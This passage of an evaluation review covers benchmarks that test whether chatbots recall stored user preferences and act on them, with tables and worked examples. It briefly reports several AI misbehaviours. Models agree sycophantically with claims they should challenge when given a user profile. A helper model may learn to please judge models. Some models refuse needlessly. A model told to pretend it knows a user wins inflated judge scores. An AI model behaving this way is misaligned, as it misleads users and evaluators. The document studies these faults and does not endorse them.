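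Testers can also replace the trait with what the user wants done about it. If Ruth's profile says she "gets anxious about money details", testers could disagree about whether a reply suits her, but they can easily check whether it follows the request "give me one figure at a time". Only Ruth can say whether that request is right for her anxiety, and a model may still recall a health or emotional preference correctly without acting on it.

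## Paired tests of recalling a preference and acting on it

Suppose Ruth has told the chatbot to give her one figure at a time, and it answers her question about freelancing with a page of figures. The chatbot may have lost the preference, or it may have had it and not used it. The paired tests of Feng and colleagues, mentioned earlier, help distinguish these two failures.

### One preference, two tests

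The researchers took 50 invented people from an existing collection and chose 20 preferences for each, 1,000 in all. Some were hobbies and tastes, and others were health conditions or emotional difficulties. For each preference, they used three versions of the conversation that reveals it. For example, one user has hay fever. In the explicit version, she says that pollen gives her hay fever every spring. In the incidental version, she asks for help with an email that happens to mention her sneezing and a plan to meet at a tea house instead of the park. In the inferential version, she describes watery eyes on windy days and asks for tablets that won't make her sleepy. The rest of her history, about 60 conversations, was the same in all three versions.

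Sixteen systems received these histories. Four were language models given the whole history in the prompt. The other 12 stored the history in various ways, retrieved parts of it later, and used GPT-4o-mini to write the replies.

Each system then took two tests in separate chats. In the recall test, the user asks "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" and a judge model compares the answer with the correct one. In the action test, she asks for a location and packing list for a spring picnic without mentioning allergies. The judge compares the reply with one the system's model wrote without memory. The system passes if its reply takes the allergy into account in a way that the other reply doesn't.

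The action test is therefore a removal test that compares one reply with memory and one without, so a model that suggests antihistamines to everyone gets no credit. The recall questions are also hard to guess, since models with no history got fewer than 3 per cent right. The judge knew which reply came from the system with memory, but when the researchers hid this in 200 comparisons, the judge changed its verdict in only 5 per cent, half in each direction.

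### The utilisation rate

Every preference ends up with one of four outcomes. Suppose a system takes both tests on 100 preferences, with these invented results:

| | Passes action test | Fails action test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes recall test | 42 | 28 |
| Fails recall test | 6 | 24 |

The utilisation rate is the share of correctly recalled preferences that the system also acts on:

utilisation rate = both passed / (both passed + only recall passed)

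The system passed the action test for 42 of the 70 preferences it recalled, or 60 per cent. Dividing all 48 action passes by 70 would give 69 per cent, which is too high because six of those passes involved preferences the system couldn't recall.

The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the whole history in its prompt, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled, averaged over the three versions of the conversation. It recalled 99 per cent of the preferences users had stated outright and acted on 82 per cent of those, but it recalled only 49 per cent of incidental preferences and acted on about half of those. Every kind of system recalled incidental preferences less often than inferential ones, probably because a detail in an email is never the subject of the conversation.

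GPT-4o-mini had a utilisation rate of only 16.3 per cent with the whole history in its prompt. A memory system called Mem0, which condenses each conversation into short facts, raised this to 54.6 per cent. The researchers suggest that a model can act on a few clear facts more easily than on a history of about 30,000 tokens. Storing and retrieving the history isn't enough in itself, since a system that searched it by shared words reached only 17.2 per cent.

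On average, systems used health preferences least and emotional ones second least. With Mem0, the rates were 45 per cent for health preferences, 38 per cent for emotional ones and 55 to 64 per cent for the other kinds. Feng and colleagues argue that it takes more reasoning to see how stress at work should affect advice about productivity than to match a restaurant to someone's favourite food. But Claude did best on these two kinds, acting on 71 per cent of each. Thirteen of the 16 systems used GPT-4o-mini, so the average mostly reflects one small model from 2024.

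### Acting without recalling

For incidental preferences, GPT-4o-mini passed 14.4 per cent of the action tests but 9.1 per cent of the recall tests. It must therefore have passed some action tests for preferences it failed to recall when asked directly. The number can be calculated from the published results for each kind of preference. The table covers the 1,000 incidental preferences.

| System | Recalled | Passed action test when recalled | Passed action test when not recalled |
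|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole history | 91 | 11 of 91 (12%) | 133 of 909 (15%) |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 309 | 141 of 309 (46%) | 129 of 691 (19%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, whole history | 561 | 264 of 561 (47%) | 112 of 439 (26%) |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, whole history | 490 | 249 of 490 (51%) | 178 of 510 (35%) |

GPT-4o-mini on its own was no more likely to pass the action test when it had recalled the preference than when it hadn't. The same was true of explicit preferences, where the pass rates were 20 and 19 per cent. So its utilisation rate may reflect almost no use of what it recalled. For the other systems, the gap between the last two columns is a better guide to that use than the utilisation rate alone. For Claude, the gap is only 16 percentage points.

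In some of the passes without recall, the reply written with memory probably suits the preference better only by chance. The memory system Zep recalled only 2.3 per cent of the incidental preferences but passed 10.8 per cent of the action tests. A swap test with another user's history would show how often this happens.

Other cases where a model passes the action test but fails the recall test may be real uses of the history. Claude recalled 22 per cent of the incidental health preferences and passed the action test on 38 per cent. A model that has read about a user's sneezing might not state that she has an allergy, since she never said so, but still suggest an indoor picnic. In that case the recall test underestimates what the model has inferred.

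Passing the action test doesn't guarantee good advice either. The judge is instructed to accept a reply if its tone or direction seems to reflect the preference, so a reply that recognizes the preference without integrating it into the advice might pass.

### Where the preference gets lost

When a system recalls an allergy and then ignores it, the fault could lie in the search, in the model's reading of what the search found, or in its use of the information. Feng and colleagues examined all 722 such failures by Mem0 and tried to repair each one in two steps:

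1. They put the conversation that revealed the preference into the prompt with the picnic request. If the reply now passed, they blamed retrieval.
2. If it still failed, they put in the bare preference, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". If this repaired the reply, they blamed comprehension, because the model had seen the conversation but missed the point. If it didn't, they blamed application.

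| How the user revealed the preference | Failures | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Incidentally | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Inferentially | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All three ways together | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

The application figure is the most reliable. In 16.2 per cent of the failures, GPT-4o-mini had the preference in plain words but didn't act on it.

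The split between retrieval and comprehension is less certain. Mem0 had passed the recall test in all these cases, so it had probably saved the preference as a short fact. The first repair gave the model the original conversation instead of that fact. Suppose Mem0 had saved "has hay fever" but failed to find it when the user asked about a picnic. If GPT-4o-mini then overlooked the sneezing in the email, the method would classify the failure as one of comprehension, even though retrieval had failed first. Trying the saved fact in the prompt before the original conversation would have avoided this.

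In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for retrieval failures more directly, by reading what the model had received before it made a decision. They studied interaction preferences, which concern how people want to be helped, such as whether the assistant should check before it sends anything or go ahead without asking.

One test used four simulated users based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, with the names and places changed. Each user had settings for 14 attributes, such as the length of replies and the number of unprompted reminders, and some settings differed between work and private life. Across 99 sessions, the users never stated their settings, but they reacted when the assistant got them wrong. Afterwards, the assistant had to choose a setting itself in new tasks.

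Without memory, the assistants chose correctly 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with 45.2 per cent expected from random choice. With Mem0, MemOS or a simple search of old messages, accuracy was still about 50 per cent. With a plain text file of notes, which the model read in full every time, it was 59.2 per cent.

The contents of the prompts help explain this difference. In a sample of decisions, the prompt included a relevant interaction preference in only 7 of 334 cases with the three retrieval systems, but in 60 of 111 with the text file. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder at work, and all the systems had stored the objection. The simple search returned the reminder but not the objection, Mem0 and MemOS returned other events, and the assistant wrongly chose to send plenty of reminders. With the text file, the prompt included the objection and the assistant chose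 correctly.

It isn't clear how often the preference was still in storage. The simple search keeps every message, so its losses must happen in retrieval. For Mem0 and MemOS, the researchers checked the stored text for only two decisions, both for the same user.

When a user wanted different things at work and at home, the assistant chose correctly in both contexts 14.4 per cent of the time after reading the whole file, compared with 21.8 per cent without memory. One user had asked to take private tasks one at a time, and the assistant often applied this preference to his work as well.

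### When the model has the preference in front of it

Retrieval is not the only problem, because a model given the right information may still fail to use it. When Wang and colleagues inverted a preference in the prompt, almost all replies changed sides, but the user was asking about the subject of that preference. Results are much worse when the model has to work out for itself that a stored fact matters.

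In *We Are What We Remember*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots playing fictional characters recall a user's past and act on it. They extracted patterns of personality and relationship from a month of real users' chats and used these patterns to generate new conversations. The test has 511 direct questions about the past and 310 situations where a past event or preference should affect the character's reply. In these situations, a reply passes only if it contains a detail or action that the model couldn't have inferred from the latest message. A character can pass without mentioning the past, for example by keeping its distance from a user who once asked it to.

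The researchers put the relevant memories directly into the prompt of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It answered 96.7 per cent of the direct questions correctly but passed only 50.7 per cent of the situations. It did worst on the 35 situations that concerned the user's preferences, failing 28. Without memory, it passed 8.7 per cent of all situations, so accidental passes were less common than in Feng and colleagues' action test.

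Some of the failures may have been reasonable replies, because the scoring assumes that one particular memory should shape each reply. Human judges also agreed with the judge model less often on these situations than on the direct questions. Still, a model that has the right memory evidently doesn't always use it.

The researchers improved the results by training a small model to predict what the user might need before the main model replied. In their example, a user once said that she likes to be alone when upset, but has recently been worrying about an interview. When she says she feels low, a search for similar messages finds the remark about being alone, and the character withdraws. The small model is meant to connect her mood with the interview instead, so that the character asks how it is going. With this addition, the system passed 59.0 per cent of the situations, including 15 of the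 35 about preferences, without being given the right memories. However, the researchers trained the small model partly on a judge's scores, so it may have learned what judges score highly as well as what users need.

An inspection of 100 of this system's remaining failures found that the relevant memory had reached the main model in 64. The sample was chosen to study failures to use memories, so the share among all failures may differ.

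A model's habits can also override a preference it has accepted. When Li and colleagues told assistants the correct setting, they chose it at least 96 per cent of the time. But for five settings, including short replies and hidden reasoning, only 60 per cent of replies matched the setting well after a correct choice, compared with 95 per cent for the other settings. For example, one assistant chose to hide its reasoning, but its reply gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day".

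Using the profile matters more when a request conflicts with a fact about the user. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) contains invented messages and calendars for 100 fictional people. The assistant must infer facts such as an illness from entries such as pharmacy visits, because no entry states them outright. The 4,810 test cases range from finding a single fact to handling a request that the assistant perhaps shouldn't simply carry out. For example, a user who takes regular medication asks, "Should I skip the little pill for a couple of days?"

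The models received all the messages and calendar entries in the prompt, so retrieval couldn't fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.8 per cent on finding single facts and 64.2 per cent on handling the difficult requests. Across the models, the most common fault on these requests was failing to recognise the constraint properly, at 38 per cent of failures. Needless refusals made up 14 per cent and unsafe actions 9 per cent.

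These scores don't give a utilisation rate, because the two kinds of task involve different facts. The difficult requests also often depend on three or more facts. If a model finds each fact 94.8 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will find all three only 85 per cent of the time. Part of the drop to 64.2 may therefore occur because the model fails to find the facts. Asking direct questions about each fact behind a request, as Feng and colleagues did, would show how much.

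Claude got full marks in all three runs on only 4.8 per cent of difficult requests. Under this measure, a request counts as a failure even if Claude earns most of the marks in every run.

### Reading the user's attributes inside the model

All these tests use a model's replies to infer what information it has. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They usually train a probe, a simple program that predicts something about the user, such as age, from these numbers.

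*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) suggests that a system can fail a recall test without having lost the information. The researchers generated 14,000 conversations in which some users stated their age, gender, race or social status at the start. Later they probed the models' activations and also asked questions such as "What is my race?" All three models largely retained the stated information internally, but some didn't state it when asked.

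Stereotypes also affected the activations. When a man who had stated his gender talked about hobbies that people associate with women, the models' internal representation of his gender could shift. The researchers could reverse the shift by adjusting the activations.

A probe may succeed just by picking up on the prompt's wording, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the information or has even inferred it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with what simple features of the text predict. For one well-known set of probes from 2024, the user's wording alone predicted age, gender, education and status almost as well as the activations did.

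Altering the activations gives better evidence, because the prompt stays the same and only the model's internal picture of the user changes. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 attributes, including income, education and emotional state. The researchers had a model read a conversation and answer multiple-choice questions about the user. They then trained one small component to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers, and another to add those numbers to the activations of a second copy that hadn't seen the conversation, until the second copy gave much the same answers about the user as the first.

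The researchers could then change an attribute by adding the average difference between, for example, users the model classed as middle earners and users it classed as low earners. In Llama-3.1-8B, this switched 78 per cent of the model's answers about the targeted attribute, while adding random numbers of the same size switched 13 per cent. The method isn't very precise, since it also switched 37 per cent of the answers about other attributes.

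Most of this evidence concerns what the model answers about the user, so it is closer to a test of recall than of action. For ordinary advice, the researchers give only examples, such as cheaper travel suggestions after they lowered the user's apparent income. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) measured the effect on recommendations. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in hints about the user's race, gender or age, then asked for five films. Where the hints changed the films most, larger changes generally came with larger differences in the model's activations between the paired conversations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing that difference while the model wrote its reply could suppress the effect, often better than telling the model to ignore demographics. In some models, removing the effect of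 one attribute also disturbed another.

These three experiments mostly concern what models infer about users from hints or stated demographics. A saved note such as "give me one figure at a time" may work differently inside the model. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on explicit statements about users scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements but only 0.43 on natural conversations with Llama.

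*Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) studies something closer to stored preferences. It identifies small parts of a model that carry a user's preferences, and finds that strengthening their influence makes replies fit the user's profile better. If the same intervention made a model pass an action test it had failed, that would suggest the preference had reached the model but had too little influence on the reply. An outside tester can't try this on ChatGPT or Claude, because it requires access to the model's activations.

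## Tests that run over many turns

In a long conversation, deleting the profile does not remove all its information from the prompt, because by the fifth message the user's own messages and the chatbot's earlier replies usually contain some of it.

### Deleting the profile or starting again

A researcher can remove the profile in two ways. One is to keep the transcript unchanged, delete the profile and generate the next reply again. The difference between the two replies is the profile's direct effect at that turn. The other is to restart from the first message without the profile and let the conversation develop differently. The difference at the same turn is the total effect, which includes the profile's influence through earlier replies.

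In a hypothetical test, Ruth has been discussing freelancing with the chatbot, and her fifth message is "So what should I do this month?" A researcher runs the conversation 40 times with her profile and 40 times without it. For each of the 80 transcripts, the researcher generates the fifth reply twice, once with the profile in the prompt and once without, and counts the replies that propose a single small step.

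| First four exchanges | Profile in the prompt for the fifth reply | No profile for the fifth reply |
|---|---|---|
| Written with the profile | 36 of 40 (90%) | 35 of 40 (87.5%) |
| Written without it | 26 of 40 (65%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Deleting the profile from conversations that were written with it lowers the rate by 2.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Rerunning the whole conversation without the profile lowers the rate from 90 to 30 per cent. Both results are correct. They differ because, by the fifth reply, the chatbot was following its own earlier suggestions, and deleting the profile leaves in place the suggestions that were written with it.

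The total effect splits exactly into two parts. Let r(h, u) be the share of fifth replies that propose a small step, given the earlier conversation *h* and the profile *u*. Write hᵤ for a conversation written with the profile, h₀ for one written without it, and ∅ for an empty profile. Then

r(hᵤ, u) − r(h₀, ∅) = [r(hᵤ, u) − r(hᵤ, ∅)] + [r(hᵤ, ∅) − r(h₀, ∅)]

The first bracket is the direct effect, 2.5 points. The second is the part that passes through the transcript, 57.5 points.

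The direct effect also depends on which transcript the researcher holds fixed. Adding Ruth's profile to a conversation written without it raises the rate from 30 to 65 per cent, because the transcript doesn't already contain the profile's information. A finding that a profile "has no effect by turn five" therefore means little unless readers know where the first four turns came from.

Whether to measure the direct or the total effect depends on the decision the test is meant to inform. A company that wants to save money by leaving the profile out of later prompts needs the direct effect, while the total effect shows whether Ruth's stored profile changed the advice she ended up with.

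Models can follow their own earlier replies. *CAPE* (2025) gave language models a 120-item personality questionnaire, and they chose option (c) only two or three times. The researchers then changed only the earlier answers in the transcript, so that each model appeared to have chosen (c) for every previous item. All the models now chose it more often, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. These are small, old models, and a repeated letter is an easier pattern to copy than a repeated kind of advice.

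### Supplying the user's side of the conversation

In a rerun, Ruth's original messages may not fit the chatbot's new replies. One solution is to script messages that make sense whatever the chatbot replies. For *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), researchers supplied the user's first message and had a model write the next four before it saw any reply. These messages could not assume that the chatbot had agreed, disagreed or mentioned a particular point, and could not add facts that would change the right answer. The researchers also asked the fifth question in a fresh chat so they could compare the two replies and see how the earlier conversation had affected the answer. They were studying the model's own persona, but the same kind of script would work for a user's profile.

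*Persistent Personas?* (2025), which also concerns personas assigned to models, uses a method that could trace a profile's effect over time. The researchers cut a long conversation at evenly spaced points and asked the same test questions after each cut, starting with an empty history. By doing this with and without Ruth's profile and comparing the answers, a tester could see how the direct effect changed as the conversation grew.

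A script leaves out Ruth's reactions. She would have responded differently to different advice, and her responses would have influenced the chatbot's later replies. A scripted test therefore captures only the part of the total effect that passes through the chatbot's own replies. A simulated user can react, but then each rerun differs partly by chance, so the researcher needs many conversations, not just many replies from one.

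Ruth is the same person when the conversation is rerun without her stored profile, so she will still mention her mother's rent, and the chatbot may still take it into account. The profile's total effect can therefore be small even when the chatbot adapts to her well.

### How a conversation changes the effect of a profile

The experiment on sycophancy by Bhattacharjee and colleagues measures direct effects. They wrote conversations of about 32,000 tokens each in advance, and each of the 14 models produced only the last reply. They measured the percentage of replies that agreed with a claim the model should have challenged. This averaged about 22 per cent with no profile and no conversation, and the table gives changes from that baseline in percentage points.

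| Earlier conversation | No profile | With the user's profile | Added by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +7.0 | 7.0 |
| Maths, science and coding | −1.5 | +2.4 | 3.9 |
| Another persona's | +2.2 | +5.0 | 2.8 |
| The same persona's | +1.7 | +3.5 | 1.8 |

The user's own profile added 7.0 points without a conversation, but only 1.8 after a conversation with the same persona. The profile of a very different persona, also without a conversation, added 0.3 points, which could be chance.

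Overlap between the profile and the conversation can't fully explain the smaller effect. The conversation on its own raised agreement by just 1.7 points. If it had already supplied the profile's information and had the same effect, agreement would have stayed about 7 points above the baseline with both in the prompt, but it was only 3.5 points above. Distance probably accounts for much of the difference, because the profile came before the conversation, and even 32,000 tokens of maths and coding after the profile cut its effect to 3.9 points.

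Comparing the results with the technical conversation instead of the empty prompt keeps the length the same. The profile then adds about 3.9 points and the persona's conversation about 3.2. Together they would add about 7 if they worked independently, but they add about 5, as one would expect if they partly duplicated each other. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude only that the profile's effect shrinks, because their statistical model couldn't clearly separate distance from duplication.

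The conversation's effect depended little on whose conversation it was. Another persona's conversation raised agreement slightly more than the user's own, and a mixture with only about 10 per cent personal content raised it by 2.4 points. Personal chat of any kind seems to act as a generic cue that makes models more agreeable. A tester who swapped only profiles and never conversations would miss this.

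The averages hide large differences between models. With no conversation, the matched profile added 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the results may not apply to chatbots that reason before they answer. Because no model wrote its own side of the earlier conversation, the experiment can't measure the total effect of a profile.

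### The same facts as a profile and as dialogue

If a model treated a fact the same way wherever it appeared, a tester could predict the effects of leakage from ordinary tests with a written profile. *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models do this, using 1,000 invented users. Each user had a short profile listing attributes such as age, education, job and nationality, and a matching conversation in which a simulated version of the user asked for career advice. Six models answered 18 multiple-choice questions from a survey of cultural values, once after reading the profile and once after reading the conversation.

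Both formats affected the answers. In general, the models' answers for two groups of users differed more when the groups were further apart in age or education. But the two formats produced different answers for the same user. To measure how much, the researchers divided the distance between the two sets of answers by the average distance when they paired a profile with a random other user's conversation. A ratio of 1 means that answers for the same user were no closer than answers for different users.

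Qwen2.5-7B had a ratio of 1.000. The reasoning model QwQ-32B had the best ratio, 0.896, which means its answers for the same user were only about 10 per cent closer than those for random pairs. All the ratios are close to 1, although Zhong and colleagues emphasise that the larger models and the reasoning model were more consistent.

Their measure may partly explain this result. It compares how often a model chose each option over the whole survey, not how it answered each question. Suppose a model chose option 1 for one question and option 5 for another after reading the profile, then swapped those answers after reading the conversation. The measure would count this as perfect agreement. Comparing the answers question by question would be a fairer test. The survey also covers workplace values, and a model might be more consistent when it gives advice. Until someone shows that it is, a tester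 can't assume that a fact will have the same effect in Ruth's messages as in her stored profile.

### Preferences stated long ago

The distance between a stated preference and a later question matters even when no personal information appears elsewhere in the conversation. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark, PrefEval, to test this in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* A user states a preference, such as disliking jazz. After several unrelated exchanges taken from real chat logs, the user asks a question, such as what to do in New Orleans, for which a generic answer would probably violate the preference. A judge model passes the reply if it respects the preference and is helpful.

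These are the results for Claude 3 Sonnet when the user had stated the preference outright. In the last column, the prompt also included a reminder to consider the user's earlier preferences.

| Length of the prompt | No reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 80% | 99% |
| 1,000 tokens | 18% | 99% |
| 3,000 tokens | 13% | 99% |
| 16,000 tokens | 8% | 87% |
| 103,000 tokens | 8% | 55% |

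At 1,000 tokens, or about five exchanges, the model almost never followed the preference without a reminder. It clearly still had the information, because a one-sentence reminder brought the score back to 99 per cent. At 103,000 tokens the reminder helped much less, so by then the model probably also had trouble finding the preference. Since the questions invite replies that break the preference, a score of 8 per cent may mean that the preference had no effect.

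The researchers also tested some models newer than Claude 3 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, but only on questions about restaurants for travellers. OpenAI's o3 followed the user's preference 71 per cent of the time after 10 exchanges and 5 per cent after 300. A reminder raised these figures to 100 and 43 per cent. After 300 exchanges, the older o1-preview followed the preference 98 per cent of the time with a reminder and 14 per cent without one.

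Claude 3 Sonnet followed a user's first preference better when the user stated others later in the conversation, even on different subjects. The researchers suggest that the later preferences drew the model's attention to preferences in general. If so, a user who often talks about her tastes may get better results than a test with a single preference would predict.

In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models. They gave each of 100 invented users a history of about 2,000 tokens, then lengthened it to 37,000, 72,000 and 142,000 tokens by inserting conversations that revealed nothing about the user. In this experiment, the users revealed their preferences only through their reactions to events over several sessions. A judge model rated each reply for awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general usefulness.

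For GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, all three ratings fell significantly at every step. They fell again when the researchers kept the total at 142,000 tokens but moved most of the irrelevant text to the end, so the distance between the preference and the question matters as well as the length of the history. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also got worse as the history grew. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no consistent decline, possibly because it made little use of the preferences even in shorter histories, so steady ratings don't necessarily show that a model keeps using preferences as the history grows.

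At 142,000 tokens, a reminder to recall preferences helped the GPT-5 models about as much as worked examples or retrieving the five most relevant exchanges, and it added only about 35 tokens to the prompt. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval helped most, but the retrieval prompt also included the reminder, so the result shows their combined benefit. On the awareness rating, a reply gets the lowest mark if it neither mentions nor reflects the preference, and higher marks mostly require a mention. The reminder could therefore raise this rating by making the models acknowledge preferences more often, without improving their advice as much.

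Multiple-choice versions of these tests can make models look better than they are. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite their four-option questions without the history, it got 56.3 per cent right, whereas random guessing would give 25. In one question, about a user who finds gym routines monotonous, three options were structured workouts and the correct one, community dancing, stood out. On true-or-false questions, which show one option at a time, the model got 54.6 per cent without the history, close to the 50 that guessing would give. With 37,000 tokens of history, GPT-5 mini scored 81.5 per cent on a sample of the true-or-false questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 67.9.

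### Preferences that change

A preference can also go out of date. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Me, Respond to Me*, built PersonaMem to test whether models track such changes. Its 20 invented users talk to a chatbot in up to 60 sessions as their circumstances change. One user likes pizza, then discovers a gluten allergy and starts looking for gluten-free food. Later she asks what to eat, and the model picks one of four replies. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the conversation history.

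The best of 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 got only about 52 per cent right with histories of up to 128,000 tokens. On average, the models scored 72 per cent on questions about why a preference had changed, but 43 per cent when they had to recommend something that fitted the current preference. They could often connect the allergy with the change in diet and still choose the wrong meal.

The wrong options in PersonaMem include both outdated and irrelevant information, so the overall score doesn't show whether a model forgot the user or failed to update its view of her. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) makes these two failures easier to tell apart by including the user's old preference among the five options whenever it has changed. For example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but she mentions only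 the new job, not the new preference. The histories cover six months and average about 163,000 tokens.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent of the questions correctly. If errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers, a quarter would fall on the old preference, but the share was higher for all 25 models. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, possibly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without the history. A model that ignored the history would tend to repeat those mistakes.

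The models had trouble working out that the preference had changed, or what it had changed to. Distance was not the main obstacle here, since two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations. But when the researchers added one sentence stating the change, accuracy rose by 11 to 22 points.

A human reader might also have trouble, because no one can infer from a new job as chief executive that a person has stopped liking Socratic discussion, and only some of the histories contain later hints of the new preference. The researchers also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate related preferences before and after life events. Only 17.5 per cent of the events were followed by large changes in several of those preferences. It is therefore often reasonable for a chatbot to keep to what the user last said, and it could ask if it isn't sure.

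A removal test would not detect that a stored preference is outdated. If a chatbot still recommends pizza to the user with the gluten allergy because of an old note, deleting the note will change the reply, and the test will correctly show that the reply depends on the profile. To find the fault, testers need a record of what the user wants now.

### Letting a model play the user

All these benchmarks use a conversation history that is fixed before the tested model answers. To study how a chatbot behaves when its own replies shape the conversation, researchers usually have another model play the user, as in the hotel-booking dialogues with personality labels described earlier.

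*PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest collections of this kind, with 1,500 user profiles and 111 tasks, such as booking a restaurant or planning a trip. A simulated user receives a profile, a task and a situation, which includes details such as the time of day and the user's device. It opens the conversation and continues until it judges the task complete or reaches a limit of 20 or 30 turns. The chatbot can receive all, part or none of the profile. Afterwards, a judge model with access to the profile scores the whole conversation.

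The researchers tested seven chatbots with 50 of the users. The chatbots completed 89 to 96 per cent of the tasks that involved one kind of service, but averaged only 1.9 to 2.3 out of 4 for personalising them. Completing tasks and personalising them appear to require different abilities. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored higher than the older Claude 3 Haiku for personalisation but completed fewer tasks. All seven models are now old, and the scores depend on how strictly the judge applied its scale.

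A personalisation score from such a conversation can't show that the chatbot used the stored profile, because the simulated user knows her own preferences and may state them. If she asks for a quiet Italian restaurant and gets one, the judge may give a high mark to a chatbot that never received her profile. Running the same users and tasks with and without the profile and comparing the scores gives an estimate of the profile's total effect. The comparison should also include the number of turns, because the profile may save the user some trouble without changing the final result. A chatbot with the profile might book the right restaurant in three messages, while one without it asks six questions and books the same restaurant.

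The size of the effect depends on how quickly the simulated user reveals what she wants. If she puts everything in her first message, the profile has little left to add. *PersonaForge* (2026) applies a removal test to the simulated user's own prompt, taking out her personality, flaws, behaviour settings or memories. Of the six features of her messages that the researchers measured, how gradually she revealed her needs changed most. Two researchers could therefore get different results for the same chatbot just because they wrote different instructions for the simulated user.

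### Checking that the simulated user shows her profile

*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* includes a check that simulated users show the traits assigned to them. The seven simulated users were help-seekers who had just learned that a relative had dementia. Each was assigned a level, from low to high, for ten traits, including neuroticism, ways of coping, resilience and reactance (a tendency to resist being told what to do). Four auditor models read each conversation without seeing these levels and estimated the traits on a scale from 1 to 5.

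When GPT-4.1 played the help-seekers, the auditors' average trait estimates had a correlation of 0.78 with the specified levels. The researchers also ran a removal test on the help-seekers, deleting the traits from the prompt but keeping the person's age, circumstances and task. The correlation was still 0.41, apparently because the auditors, or the model playing the user, could guess part of the personality from those details. The difference of 0.37 is therefore better evidence than the 0.78 that the help-seekers showed their specified traits.

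Including the traits in the prompt made the auditors' estimates follow the intended order much more closely. On a stricter measure, the share of estimates that fell in the specified band of low, medium or high rose only from 53 to 63 per cent. The test covered only five distinct personalities, since two of the seven help-seekers were copies with a different age or gender, and every conversation concerned the same crisis.

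Some traits were also harder to judge. A single auditor's reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.87 for traits from the Big Five personality test but only 0.49 for reactance. Averaging the four auditors raised the reliability for reactance to 0.79. When a trait is hard to see in writing, a tester who relies on one auditor may therefore reject a good simulation or accept a bad one.

A simulated user who passes this check also reveals her profile through her messages. If an auditor can tell from Ruth's messages that she is anxious about money, the chatbot may be able to tell too, even without a stored profile. To help measure this leakage, the tester can show the auditor only her first message, then her first two, and so on. While the auditor still can't identify the trait, the chatbot has little information about it outside the stored profile, so a removal test is easy to interpret.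 Once the auditor can identify it, finding no difference between replies with and without the profile may just mean that the chatbot has learned about Ruth from what she wrote.

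## How well model judges and people recognise a fitting reply

Removing or swapping Ruth's profile can show that the profile changed the chatbot's advice, but someone still has to judge whether the change suits her. Researchers usually use a judge model for this because it can score thousands of replies quickly and cheaply. Judge models do fairly well at checking replies against a written answer, but much worse at predicting what the user would think. People judging for a stranger have some of the same trouble.

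### Three ways to set up a judge

In the simplest set-up, the judge model receives the profile, the question and one reply, and scores the reply. The meaning of the score depends on the instructions. In *MAPLE* (2026), which describes an assistant with memory, a reply gets 5 out of 5 if it naturally works in several of the user's relevant traits, and a helpful generic reply gets 3. If Ruth asked how compound interest works, the best reply would be a plain explanation, which would score 3.

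The judge can also compare two replies, but their order can affect the verdict. Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) found in *UXBench Pro* that reversing the order changed their judge's verdict in 9.3 per cent of comparisons, so they ran each comparison both ways and averaged the results. Judge models also rarely declare a tie. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people who compared replies for helpfulness were neutral 31 per cent of the time, while four judge models were neutral at most 4 per cent of the time. Such a judge will nearly always pick a winner, even if the profile made no real difference to the replies.

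The third set-up uses an answer key. Before generating any replies, the researcher lists what a fitting reply should contain, and the judge marks each item without knowing which condition the reply came from. For Ruth's question about freelancing, the list might require the reply to protect the income her parent relies on and ask her for no more than one figure. The judge doesn't need her profile, but the list's quality depends on how well the researcher understands what Ruth needs. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) uses a related method, in which the judge extracts every claim a reply makes about the user and checks it against what the user has revealed. This catches invented facts, but a reply can get all the facts right and still give bad advice.

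### Rewarding a mention of the profile

The judges described earlier, which reward a reply for naming the user's traits, may do so even without a profile to check against. For *APM* (2026), researchers told the model Qwen3.5-27B to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A judge model, also without a profile, raised the model's average score for personalisation by 369 per cent. The scale ran from 1 to 10, so the average must have risen from 2.1 or less to at least 4.7.

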